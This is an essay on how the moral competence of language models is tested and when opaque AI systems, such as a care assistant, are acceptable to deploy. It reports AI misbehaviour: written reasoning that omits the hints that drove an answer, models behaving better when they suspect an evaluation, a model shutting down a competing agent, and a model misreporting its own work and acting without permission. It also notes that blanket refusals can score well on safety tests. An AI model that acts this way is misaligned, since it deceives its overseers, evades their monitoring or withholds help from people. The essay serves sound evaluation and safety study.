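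Anderson and Anderson instead compared their program, GenEth, with ethicists. GenEth, a successor to MedEthEx, learns readable principles from cases in several areas. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, accepting refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. Individual ethicists' agreement with the program ranged from 75% to 100%.

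The 100% came from the project's own ethicist. Without that person, the overall figure falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. Still, whenever the ethicists split, most of them agreed with GenEth. They disagreed with it most about when to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, a question people find hard.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that a test of this kind considers only a machine's decisions, not the reasoning behind them. Winfield and colleagues report this objection and strongly agree that verifying how the machine decides would be better. That is possible with GenEth, whose principle for assisted driving is only a few lines long. A language model contains no such principle to check, so people have to rely much more on its behaviour.

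### How people rate a model's moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of these tests on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They asked 68 philosophy students why each of ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. They paired the best student answer about each act with the first answer GPT-4 gave. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in each pair, and only seven of them guessed that a computer had written any.

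The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair than the student's, and agreed with them more. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were moderate. On agreement, GPT-4 led by an average of 2.1 points out of a possible 10, roughly equivalent to choosing GPT-4 six times and the student four times.

Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair. The participants identified the chatbot's answer about 71% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one, perhaps partly because its answers were better. But 70% of the participants mentioned word choice as a clue, and just as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority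 of LLMs*, argues that style explains the high ratings. The acts, such as armed robbery, were also easy to judge, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations of verdicts they already agreed with.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used harder questions and a stronger human comparison. In their first study, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In Scientific American, the cognitive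 scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such results with skepticism because the column's problems are so difficult.

The word "perceived" in the title of the paper by Dillion and colleagues matters because a rater reads one side of a family quarrel and two replies, and never learns whether following either reply made things better. Patients rating a doctor can similarly tell whether she listened, but often not whether she chose the right drug. Ratings also depend on more than the advice. In other experiments, people trusted a human adviser more than an AI that gave identical advice. Aharoni and colleagues worried that people might accept harmful guidance because it sounds good. A more fluent model could increase that risk while receiving higher ratings.

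### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even if experts replaced the raters and approved every verdict, the model might still have reached those verdicts in a way that will fail on the next case. Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, made this argument in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may produce a convincing imitation of moral reasoning by repeating patterns from its training text.

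The difference affects how well we can predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a model has learned that people approve of respecting an adult's refusal. It will correctly accept the refusal when a woman who understands the risk declines her pill. But she might instead refuse because she thinks she has already taken it, when the pillbox shows that she hasn't. The two stories may share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on the wording will accept the refusal again. Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to expose imitation, alongside tests that look for positive evidence of competence. They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations, and that the people who use a model around the world will have different moral views.

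Most existing tests don't go this far. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models:

| What the researchers tested | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdict | 68 |
| The reasons it gives for the verdict | 33 |
| Whether it picks out the morally relevant facts | 23 |
| Whether users can steer it towards a different ethical outlook | 13 |
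| Whether it notices that it needs more information | 3 |

Nearly all the papers also gave the model a case in which someone had already selected the relevant facts. For the reminder robot, such a case might read: "A competent patient refuses a heart drug after hearing that missing it is dangerous." The robot in the flat instead receives an evening of talk about a grandson, with a television in the background and a remark that the new pills make her dizzy. It has to notice that the remark explains the refusal and that the doctor should be told. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability *moral sensitivity*, and found only one paper that made models extract the relevant details from raw information.

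They also object to how researchers score the answers. Researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer in 52 of the papers, and asked whether a verdict was reasonable in only 10. A test that accepts only one reply to the woman with dementia who asks for her dead husband will mark some good replies wrong. Newer models may also have seen the older tests during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

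### Testing the reasoning and the noticing

MoReBench, a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, addresses the complaint about verdicts by grading the reasoning a model writes down. It has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. For a dilemma about the reminder robot, a criterion might be that the answer considers whether the woman understood the risk. A model can earn credit for good reasoning even if the grader would have decided differently. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that Chiu and colleagues found that larger models did not predictably reason better, and that models favoured some ethical theories over others.

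Huang and colleagues had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and had another language model estimate how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next. Drawing on several theories may help, since forcing models to use a single theory in a separate experiment reduced their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. People also switch theories when they think about a hard choice, for example by asking first who would be hurt and then what they promised.

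These figures rest on rough estimates. The leading theory at a step averaged only 24 to 29 points out of 100, when an even split among five theories would give each one 20, so a small change in the scores could count as a switch. The language model that did the scoring also rarely rated a switch as justified, while human annotators rated 94% of the switches they checked as logically justified.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used neither kind of grader. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 short moral cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. Then they repeated the cases with distractions, such as an emotional but unrelated story, irrelevant details, or an earlier chat about something else. If a model had identified the right features in the plain case, its list should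 have stayed much the same.

To compare the lists, they used a program that turns each piece of text into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two such lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while the same model's answers to two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller and weaker model often fell to about that lower level when distracted, so the measure can detect failure.

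These are good results, and better than most earlier work had suggested. They would be easier to interpret if we also knew the score a model gets when it answers the same plain case twice, since even that score would be below 1. The distractions also often changed how many features a model listed, which Kilov and colleagues think was mostly a change of format. They acknowledge that stable answers aren't enough. A model that replied "consider harm, fairness and consent" to every case would get a perfect score without detecting anything about the cases.

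A model can also identify the relevant features of a case and still choose differently because of an irrelevant one. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to play a character who has to decide, for example, how much of a mistaken €30 credit to return. They first described something good, bad or neutral that the character had done in an unrelated matter, and the models' choices varied with this history. This isn't clearly a moral failure, because a model playing a dishonest character should perhaps keep the money. But developers often give agents a role and a record of earlier actions, and a test that presents each decision alone would miss the effect.

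### Do ethics tests measure ethics?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

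| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams is 81.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score and advertise this as moral progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The score would reflect some intelligence, which a model needs to see why a remark is cruel, but a model could know exactly what honesty requires and still deceive people, as a swindler may. The more capable models did no better on the two tests of how models tend to act, and they were more likely to flatter the user. All these models are now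 old, so the figures for current ones may differ.

More recent work has found a similar pattern in judgements about life and death. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. Takemoto compared their preferences with those of people around the world who had played an online game called the Moral Machine. The distance D between a model's preferences and the human average shrank with the number of parameters S:

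D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human average, since its distance is 10^(−0.10), or 0.79, times as great. Closer is not necessarily better. Players of the Moral Machine tended to prefer sparing the young over the old, but German rules from 2017, which Winfield and colleagues quote, prohibit cars from making any such distinction by age, so a model that matched the players perfectly would break those rules.

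### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

One way to check whether a model decided for the right reasons is to ask it to explain its decision. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that verdicts alone can't distinguish valid reasoning from a lucky association in the training data, and they built a benchmark that grades the reasoning a model writes. MoReBench also grades written reasoning, but what a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

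Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a few worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it with arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for models that reason at length before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

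Moral explanations are especially hard to check because a good reason is nearly always available. Suppose the robot calls the woman's daughter and explains that it was worried about her heart. The explanation is sensible, but the real cause could be that the daughter's name had come up a minute earlier. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked models to describe their own ethics and received learned, cautious answers. They concede that there is no settled way to tell whether such an account reports what happened inside the model, justifies the answer afterwards or is just role-play.

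Testers can get around the problem to some extent by ignoring the explanation and changing the situation. If danger to her health really drove the call, then changing the danger should change the decision, and changing the daughter's name should not. For a resident who has refused a pill, the tests might look like this:

| Change to the situation | Should the robot's decision change? |
|---|---|
| The pill is a heart drug instead of a vitamin | Yes |
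| She thinks she has already taken it, and she hasn't | Yes |
| Her name is Fatima instead of Margaret | No |
| She has just talked about football for ten minutes | No |

This is still a test of behaviour, but it partly answers Arnold and Scheutz's objection because it gives evidence about the reasons for a decision without relying on the model's own account. The robot described earlier that waited equally long over a vitamin and a heart drug would have failed on the top row. However, the method works only for causes that testers think of, and few would have tried the name Michael on the model that answered him in German.

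### Models that suspect a test

Even well-designed tests reveal little about a model's behaviour in ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

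A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may behave no differently. Testers can hardly find out whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour, because they may have too few cases for comparison. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 cases without suspicion remain. Even if it behaves perfectly in all 40, by the rule of three its failure rate when it suspects nothing could still be about 7%. Testers also can't be sure that it suspected nothing in those 40, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

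A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may also behave well in ordinary work if it suspects a test just as often there. Drivers who think any car might be an unmarked police car keep to the speed limit everywhere for the same reason. The worst case is a model that can reliably tell tests from ordinary work. Test scenarios are often recognisable because they are too neat, for example when a model that has just learned it will be replaced also happens to find the password it would need to prevent this.

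One remedy is to build tests from real conversations and real working files, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Another is to intervene inside the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found and suppressed internal patterns linked to the suspicion of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended on that suspicion. Suppressing such patterns may also disturb other things in the model, so the result is not conclusive.

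### Why behaviour still counts

People also judge one another largely by behaviour. A hospital that hires a nurse reads her references, watches her on the ward and listens to complaints, but doesn't inspect her brain. Her account of her own motives may be unreliable, since people too present themselves as better than they are, as Neuman and colleagues note. She may also be kinder when a supervisor is present. If such faults made behavioural evidence worthless, nobody could know that a nurse was kind. Bohn defends a behavioural test for machines in *The Moral Turing Test* and has since replied to criticism from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot.

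In some ways, testers can learn more from a model's behaviour than from a nurse's. They can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one word each time, without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can also give it emergencies that they couldn't ethically stage for a person, and compare its choices with what goes on inside it.

A hospital can draw wider conclusions about a nurse than about a language model, and from less evidence, because its managers know a great deal about people. A nurse who has been gentle with fifty patients will probably be gentle with the next one, and if she isn't, it will probably be for a familiar reason such as exhaustion or a grudge. Nobody has comparable experience of how language models go wrong. Training on insecure code made some of them praise the enslavement of humans, while careless paperwork doesn't make a nurse cruel. A model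 can therefore pass tests that would be convincing for a person and still have a fault that no one thought to look for.

The best evidence about the nurse is her record over years of ordinary shifts, most of which she worked without anyone watching to grade her. A model could build a similar record in use, and much faster with millions of users. But developers currently replace their leading models every few months, and one version's good conduct is only indirect evidence about the next.

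## When is an opaque system acceptable to use?

A health service that wants care assistants for its patients can't wait until one version has worked well for years, because by then the maker will have replaced it. Suppose a public service is deciding whether to buy an assistant for 5,000 flats. The assistant runs on a large language model, reminds residents to take their pills and talks with them. If a resident refuses her pills, it decides whether to remind her again, leave her alone or call a nurse. It did well in tests, but nobody can prove that it will behave well or say exactly why it gives a particular answer.

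That question is about *acceptability*, the judgement that people may use a system even though it might still behave wrongly. Philosophers disagree about what would support this judgement. Depending on whom it consulted, the service might ask for reasons, good behaviour, a record of good results, or limits on what the assistant can do.

### Reasons the assistant can give

The Andersons set the most demanding standard in 2007. They argued that a machine that makes correct ethical judgements, but has no principles to justify them, lacks "something essential to being accepted as an ethical agent". They compared this with Kant's distinction between a person who acts from duty and one whose acts merely agree with it. They also had practical reasons for requiring principles. People will doubt that a machine can behave ethically, and will want to hear a principle that seems reasonable to them. A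 principle can also guide the machine in situations its designers didn't foresee.

The care assistant could easily cite a principle. If it calls the nurse after a resident refuses her heart drug, and her son asks why, it can answer that respect for her choice has to give way when she is in danger and seems confused. But unlike the Andersons' own programs, which could cite only principles they had used, a language model can cite one that played no part in its decision, as the experiments with hidden hints suggest. The assistant therefore meets the Andersons' standard as worded but may still defeat its purpose.

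Their standard is also about accepting a machine as an ethical agent, and the service can use a machine without accepting it as one. It may still owe its residents explanations. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people are entitled to explanations from institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. They need to know the rules so that they can plan, and how the institution applied those rules so that they can object to a mistake. She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy".

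Suppose the assistant writes notes on each resident, the service uses them to decide who gets home visits, and one woman loses hers. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the service stops visits for people who manage their medicines alone, and that the notes describe her as one of them. She can then reply that a neighbour has been sorting her pills. A description of the model's neurons would be useless to her. The service can give her the reasons she needs if its staff decide by a published rule and treat the notes as evidence she may dispute. If the model itself ranks the residents, the service can't give her those reasons because it doesn't know what the ranking depends on.

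Vredenburgh's right thus does more to limit which decisions the service may hand over to a machine than which machine it may buy. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He thinks that people who are refused a loan or put on a no-fly list deserve reasons, and he complains that the debate has been about how to make opaque systems explainable, when people could simply bar them from such decisions. For other tasks, he thinks demanding explanations is counterproductive. A program that sorts moles into malignant and harmless ones may work well precisely because it doesn't use reasons that a dermatologist could put into words. The patient may still want to know why the program classified her mole as malignant, but she can have a biopsy, which is a better check than an explanation.

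### Brophy's ten criteria

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, considers the older standards obsolete for language models. He assumes that these models are not moral agents and understand nothing about morality, and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. He calls the demand for full transparency a category error, because it treats a network as if it were a mind whose reasons one could look up. Strict predictability and consistency, he thinks, would rule out the flexibility that hard cases require. He proposes ten criteria instead, which might apply to the care assistant like this:

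| Criterion | What the assistant would have to do | How Brophy would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Respond to refusals in ways people widely accept | Expert panels judge its answers |
| Context sensitivity | Notice that a resident refuses because the pills make her dizzy | The same panels |
| Normative integrity | Take as much care with a rude resident as with a charming one | Stress tests, and audits of the training data for bias |
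| Metaethical awareness | Admit that families disagree about what a daughter should know | Signs of uncertainty in its answers to contested questions |
| Systemic resilience | Ignore a visitor who tells it to unlock the pills | Simulated attacks |
| Trustworthiness | Deserve the residents' reliance on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys, and how far people rely on it |
| Corrigibility | Stop ringing at night once staff tell it to | Speed and success of corrections |
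| Partial transparency | Give the nurse a useful account of why it called | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of the account |
| Functional autonomy | Handle an ordinary evening without staff | Tasks it completes alone, within ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Find a decent solution that nobody taught it | Open-ended problems, judged by people |

Resilience and corrigibility are the properties the service can come closest to measuring. Testers can try 500 ways of persuading the assistant to unlock the pills and count how many work, though the count covers only attacks they have thought of. They can also tell it to stop ringing the nurse at night about vitamins and time how long it takes to stop. But retraining a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others, as training on insecure code did, so the testers would have to repeat all their other tests after each correction.

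Concordance is harder to measure. Brophy asks the assistant to stay within the range of responses that people could defend, not to agree with any particular person, and somebody has to decide how wide that range is. Suppose ten experts read 100 of its answers. Perhaps 99 would pass if only one expert had to find an answer defensible, and 85 if six did. The criterion doesn't specify which figure the service should use.

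Bad behaviour can score well on several of the other measures. An assistant that added "people disagree about this" to every answer would look well aware of moral disagreement. One that never called a nurse would get top marks for autonomy if that measure had no clause about ethical limits. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned about tests with this weakness. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, but it leaves a person in crisis without help. The company recommends measuring both kinds of mistake, which here would mean counting unnecessary calls to the nurse as well as missed ones.

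Moral imagination can also conflict with concordance. Brophy's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery, an act his society condemns. A model trained on texts from that time might produce the same condemnation, and Brophy would like one that could go beyond its training. A panel of respected Missourians in the 1840s would have failed a model that did so on concordance. Assessors could tell moral insight from moral error only if they already knew which norms were mistaken.

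Brophy concedes that capacities such as moral imagination are hard to measure precisely in open-ended settings, that current tools can't rigorously guarantee moral competence, and that his criteria are partly aspirational. The criteria suggest good questions to ask about the assistant, but the service couldn't reach a decision by adding up the answers.

The account of partial transparency is the weakest part of the proposal. Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", a good ethical justification that the model composes after the decision and that may not describe its cause. He rightly points out that people often do the same. But he also expects these justifications to help developers find "moral bugs". Suppose the assistant calls the nurse far more often for one resident than for her neighbours, and each time gives her breathing as the reason. If the real cause is her accent, engineers who believe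 the explanation will work on how the assistant monitors breathing and miss the bias.

### A record of good results

Medicine has long accepted treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Alex John London drew on such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that when people poorly understand the causes of a disease, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one may harm patients, and the explanation may be wrong anyway. He wanted each system to be carefully validated for a particular use.

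Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a theory to support this view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it usually gives true results. Evidence for that includes tests of the software, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, its past successes and failures, and what experts know about the problem. They added that a reliable output doesn't settle what the doctor should do. For example, a system may correctly predict that an operation would lengthen a patient's life, but the patient may not want the operation.

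Suppose a trial finds that night carers call the nurse too late after 12 of 10,000 dangerous refusals, while the assistant calls too late after 4 of 10,000. The argument from reliability is then strong for this one task, because a carer's ability to explain a delay doesn't help a resident who dies waiting for the nurse.

But a system can be accurate about past records and still be dangerous to use. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One readable model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the model would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers also had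 a neural network that made more accurate predictions, but they decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. London would validate the system for the decision itself, which is right, but a trial of sending asthmatics home might have revealed the mistake through deaths, while the readable model revealed it without putting patients at risk.

Unlike the model behind the assistant, aspirin also stays the same from one decade to the next.

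Someone who rejects the assistant because it is opaque still has to explain why the carers, whose minds are opaque too, are acceptable. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that people often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold one another. People explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, and the paper argues that explanations at that level should be enough for machines too. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to trace every parameter before buying a system. It doesn't help much with a language model, which readily gives such explanations, because they may not be true.

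A double standard can also be justified. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One good reason to be stricter with the assistants is that all 5,000 are copies. A carer who confuses two drugs with similar names puts the residents of one building at risk, but an update that makes the assistant confuse them puts everyone who takes either drug at risk on the same night, and there may not be enough nurses to answer the calls. The assistant could therefore perform better than the carers on average and still do far more harm on its worst night than they would on theirs.

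### An envelope around the assistant

Robbins would ask what the service knows about the assistant besides how it reasons. In robotics, a machine's *envelope* is the space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi observed that robots succeed when people build suitable surroundings for them. A dishwasher works well because it is a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would have to tell a plate from a tablet computer. Robbins turned this condition for success into one for acceptable use. He argues that people may use an opaque machine if they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, and use that knowledge to prevent harm.

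The Go-playing program AlphaGo passes easily because it produces a legal Go move for any input, and no legal move hurts anybody. Corti, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, also passes. It answers only yes or no, and when it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, as long as the operators don't come to rely on its "no" answers. A robot that decided which patients a hospital should treat first would fail, since nobody could list everything patients might tell it or foresee how it might harm them.

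Voice assistants for the home fail too. In May 2018 a woman reported that her Amazon Echo had recorded a private conversation with her husband and sent it to one of his employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard the conversation as a series of commands. The care assistant is in much the same position:

| What people need to know | What the service knows about the assistant |
|---|---|
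| Function | "Helping residents", unless the service narrows it |
| Inputs | Anything anyone says in the flat, including people on television |
| Outputs | A short list of actions, but any sentence at all |
| Boundaries | One flat and one phone line, if engineers block everything else |
| Training data | The fine-tuning examples, and very little about the pretraining text |

Uncurated data removes the last of these. For a face recognition system, Robbins wants to know at least how many faces the developers used and how they break down by age, sex and ethnicity. People who have these facts know where to be careful. For example, developers trained programs for detecting skin cancer mostly on pictures of fair skin, and the programs do worse on dark skin. A clinic that knows this can test the programs on darker-skinned patients first or not use them for those patients.

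The assistant's maker could publish how many words of web text the model was trained on, and perhaps which sites supplied most of them. The service still wouldn't know how often those pages treat an old person's refusal as mere stubbornness, or how many were written in Bengali, so it wouldn't know which residents it should test the assistant for most carefully. Even a complete list of the contents might not be enough, because the effect of some examples depends on the rest of the data, as the lists of numbers for Michael showed.

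This gap matters less when the outputs are harmless. Robbins thinks people may use a machine they know little about if they constrain it enough. If the service limited the model to playing one of twenty recorded reminders or calling the nurse, the service would need to know much less about the web text. But the residents would lose the conversation, which may be what they liked about the service.

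Brophy doubts that rigid rules can supervise a much more capable model, because it might evade them or learn only to appear obedient. This is a reason to prefer physical limits where possible. For example, a model can't get extra tablets from a dispenser that releases only those prescribed, although it might persuade a visitor to get more from the chemist.

An envelope can also be objectionable in itself. Driverless cars would be safest on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, but Robbins admits that such roads might not be worth having. In a flat, the equivalent would be sensors on the bed, the fridge and the bathroom door, which would make the resident's behaviour much easier for the assistant to interpret but leave her little privacy. Robbins also accepts that his standard would exclude a general-purpose AI, which in 2019 he thought was not even on the horizon. General-purpose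 models are now ordinary products, so anyone who adopts his standard has to reject many systems that people already use.

### Waymo's safety record

Robbins concluded that driverless cars were unacceptable as well, because almost anything can happen on a road and a car's mistake can kill. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). On those figures, taking the cars off the road because they are opaque would mean accepting more injury crashes.

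Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are too rare to compare precisely. On American roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Human averages also usually include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat the average while driving worse than a careful taxi driver. A fall in the total could also hide a rise for one group, such as cyclists, who never agreed to take part.

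A count of injury crashes misses bad driving that injures nobody. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but California still found the incidents unacceptable. It let the cars continue on city streets, so in Robbins's terms it made their envelope smaller. Waymo's cars have always driven only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped, and that envelope partly explains their good safety record.

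The service has no figure for its care assistant comparable to police crash records, because nobody records how many residents an assistant has frightened, flattered or worn down. The service might count late calls and falls, find fewer of both, and not notice that residents had stopped phoning their friends. Good results would not settle every complaint either, since a woman may object to a microphone in her bedroom even if it would make her safer.

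### Residual risk in European law

Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system may go ahead only if the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains after safety measures, is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act doesn't require proof that the system is safe. The provider must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, and identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and training they need.

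The Act sets no number for acceptable risk and no way to weigh a late call against a broken confidence. It does require providers to test against measures and thresholds they have fixed in advance, which is a useful constraint. If a provider commits to at most 5 late calls in 10,000 dangerous refusals and the tests find 7, it can't raise the limit to 10 afterwards, though it could have chosen 10 at the start. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm vulnerable groups, which would include many of the residents.

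Article 9 covers the care assistant only if the Act classifies it as high-risk. That category includes certain listed uses, such as triage of patients in emergency care, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. An assistant that only chats and gives reminders might fall outside both groups. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties apply, a service that wants these protections has to write them into its contract.

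### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already rely on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to AI developers and regulators, partly because writing the argument out is a good way to find its weak points. A safety case for the care assistant might start from the claim that the service may put it in 5,000 flats, and support that with narrower claims:

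- It can't release more than the prescribed dose. (Engineers have verified the dispenser's small control program.)
- It calls the nurse too late after fewer than 5 in 10,000 dangerous refusals. (A trial measured this.)
- It rarely manipulates residents. (A trained filter checks its sentences, and a social worker interviews some of the residents.)
- Staff can switch it off within a minute. (They practise every month.)

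The evidence for different lines comes from different standards. The third line is clearly much weaker than the others, which a single overall score would have hidden, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges with each increase in capability. By November the company had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also requires a safety review before its employees may use a new model for practical work, and another before the model's release. Its safeguards come in several layers, so that one failure isn't decisive. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Three filters that each miss 10%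 of bad actions would together miss 1 in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they all missed the same ones.

OpenAI has judged at least one finished model unacceptable. In late September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes at length the reasons OpenAI gave the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. A care assistant with the same faults might tell the nurse that a resident had taken her pill when it had never checked.

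OpenAI could reject the model without knowing why it had become worse. It compared the model's behaviour with its predecessor's, which is roughly what Brophy recommends. But this comparison can't show that the predecessor was good enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

OpenAI made that decision itself, and it has an obvious interest in releasing its products. Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders examine its arguments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case for its most capable models. Anthropic argues in it that these models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than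 it believes.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. It did so because of how its models behaved in deliberately extreme tests. In one test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competitor.

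METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

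Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. METR also reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to other private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

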